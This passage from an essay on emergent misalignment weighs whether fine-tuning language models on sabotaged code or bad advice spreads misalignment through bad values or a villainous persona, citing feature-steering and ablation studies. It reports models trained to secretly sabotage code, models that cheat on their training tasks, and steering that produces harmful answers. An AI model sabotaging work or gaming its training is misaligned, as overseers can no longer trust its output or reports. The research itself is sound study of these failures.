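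On the rival reading, the model selects a type of character. In the text it learned from, people who secretly sabotage code tend to be malicious in other ways too, so training it to sabotage code makes it write as such a person would. This explains the security course result, because a teacher who writes flawed code on request isn't malicious. It can also explain the aesthetic preferences, if people with those tastes tend to write in a hostile or provocative way.

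*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models as people. It proposes studying how models generalise from their training data instead, for instance by measuring how similar the model's internal states are for different examples. This approach is less distinct from the other two readings than it seems. If the internal states for flawed code resemble those for praise of dictators, we still need to know in what respect they are similar, and the obvious candidates are badness and bad character.

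### Bad values or a bad character

Several studies of internal states support the character reading. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature whose strength controlled the effect, and found that a little further training on harmless examples could reverse it. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. In Gemma 3 27B, they strengthened a single feature that responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. This made 62 percent of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after harmful training. Strengthening random features had almost no effect.

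In the smaller Gemma 2 9B, three features produced three kinds of bad behaviour: fantasies of being worshipped, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. Several characters would explain this variety better than a single scale from good to bad.

The team then searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did. Training on answers a villain would give may therefore have more effect than training on stories about villains, though the style of machine-written text could also explain the difference.

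In Nadaf's study, Qwen2.5 14B read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference between the model's internal states reflected who was supposed to be speaking. When Nadaf removed this difference throughout training on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random part of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5 percent. When Nadaf added the difference to the original model, without any training, up to 45.4 percent of its answers were misaligned.

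This shows that the difference matters, but not which of the two readings is right, because a reckless adviser is also a bad one. The part that Nadaf removed could represent a type of speaker, or the badness of what such a speaker does. Removing it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so there may have been nothing to spread. The contrast that best supports the character reading did not reappear in this model's answers. After training on flawed code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8 percent after training on the same code for a course.

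A better experiment would separate character from value. Researchers could compare two equally decent speakers with different personalities, such as a stern doctor and a cheerful one, and also compare good and bad things that don't involve a speaker, such as a sound bridge and a cracked one. If removing the difference between the bridges during training prevented misalignment, that would be evidence for a general representation of good and bad.

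*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a result from Anthropic that fits both readings. Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly, but not if they had first read documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour. How a model classifies its own conduct therefore seems to affect what it does next, whether it classifies that conduct as bad or as what a bad person does.

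*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after misalignment and less harmful after retraining. The misaligned models could apparently still recognise harm while doing more of it. If training had completely flipped their values, we might expect them to approve of their own behaviour. However, the shift in truth scores that Sturgeon and colleagues measured in misaligned models suggests that the training may change some judgements as well as conduct.

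On the character reading, a model resembles a novelist who can write both Gonse and Picquart. She has to understand injustice to write either man convincingly, whichever one she agrees with. Training that replaced an honest character with a dishonest one could then remove the model's apparent concern for justice but leave its concept of justice intact. Researchers could test this by asking a misaligned model to judge new disputes over wages and wills, then giving it the chance to cheat someone in a similar dispute. If it judged the disputes accurately but still cheated, it would have kept the ability to recognise injustice without the motivation to avoid it. If its verdicts changed along with its conduct, that would support the internalist's view that the ability and the motivation go together.
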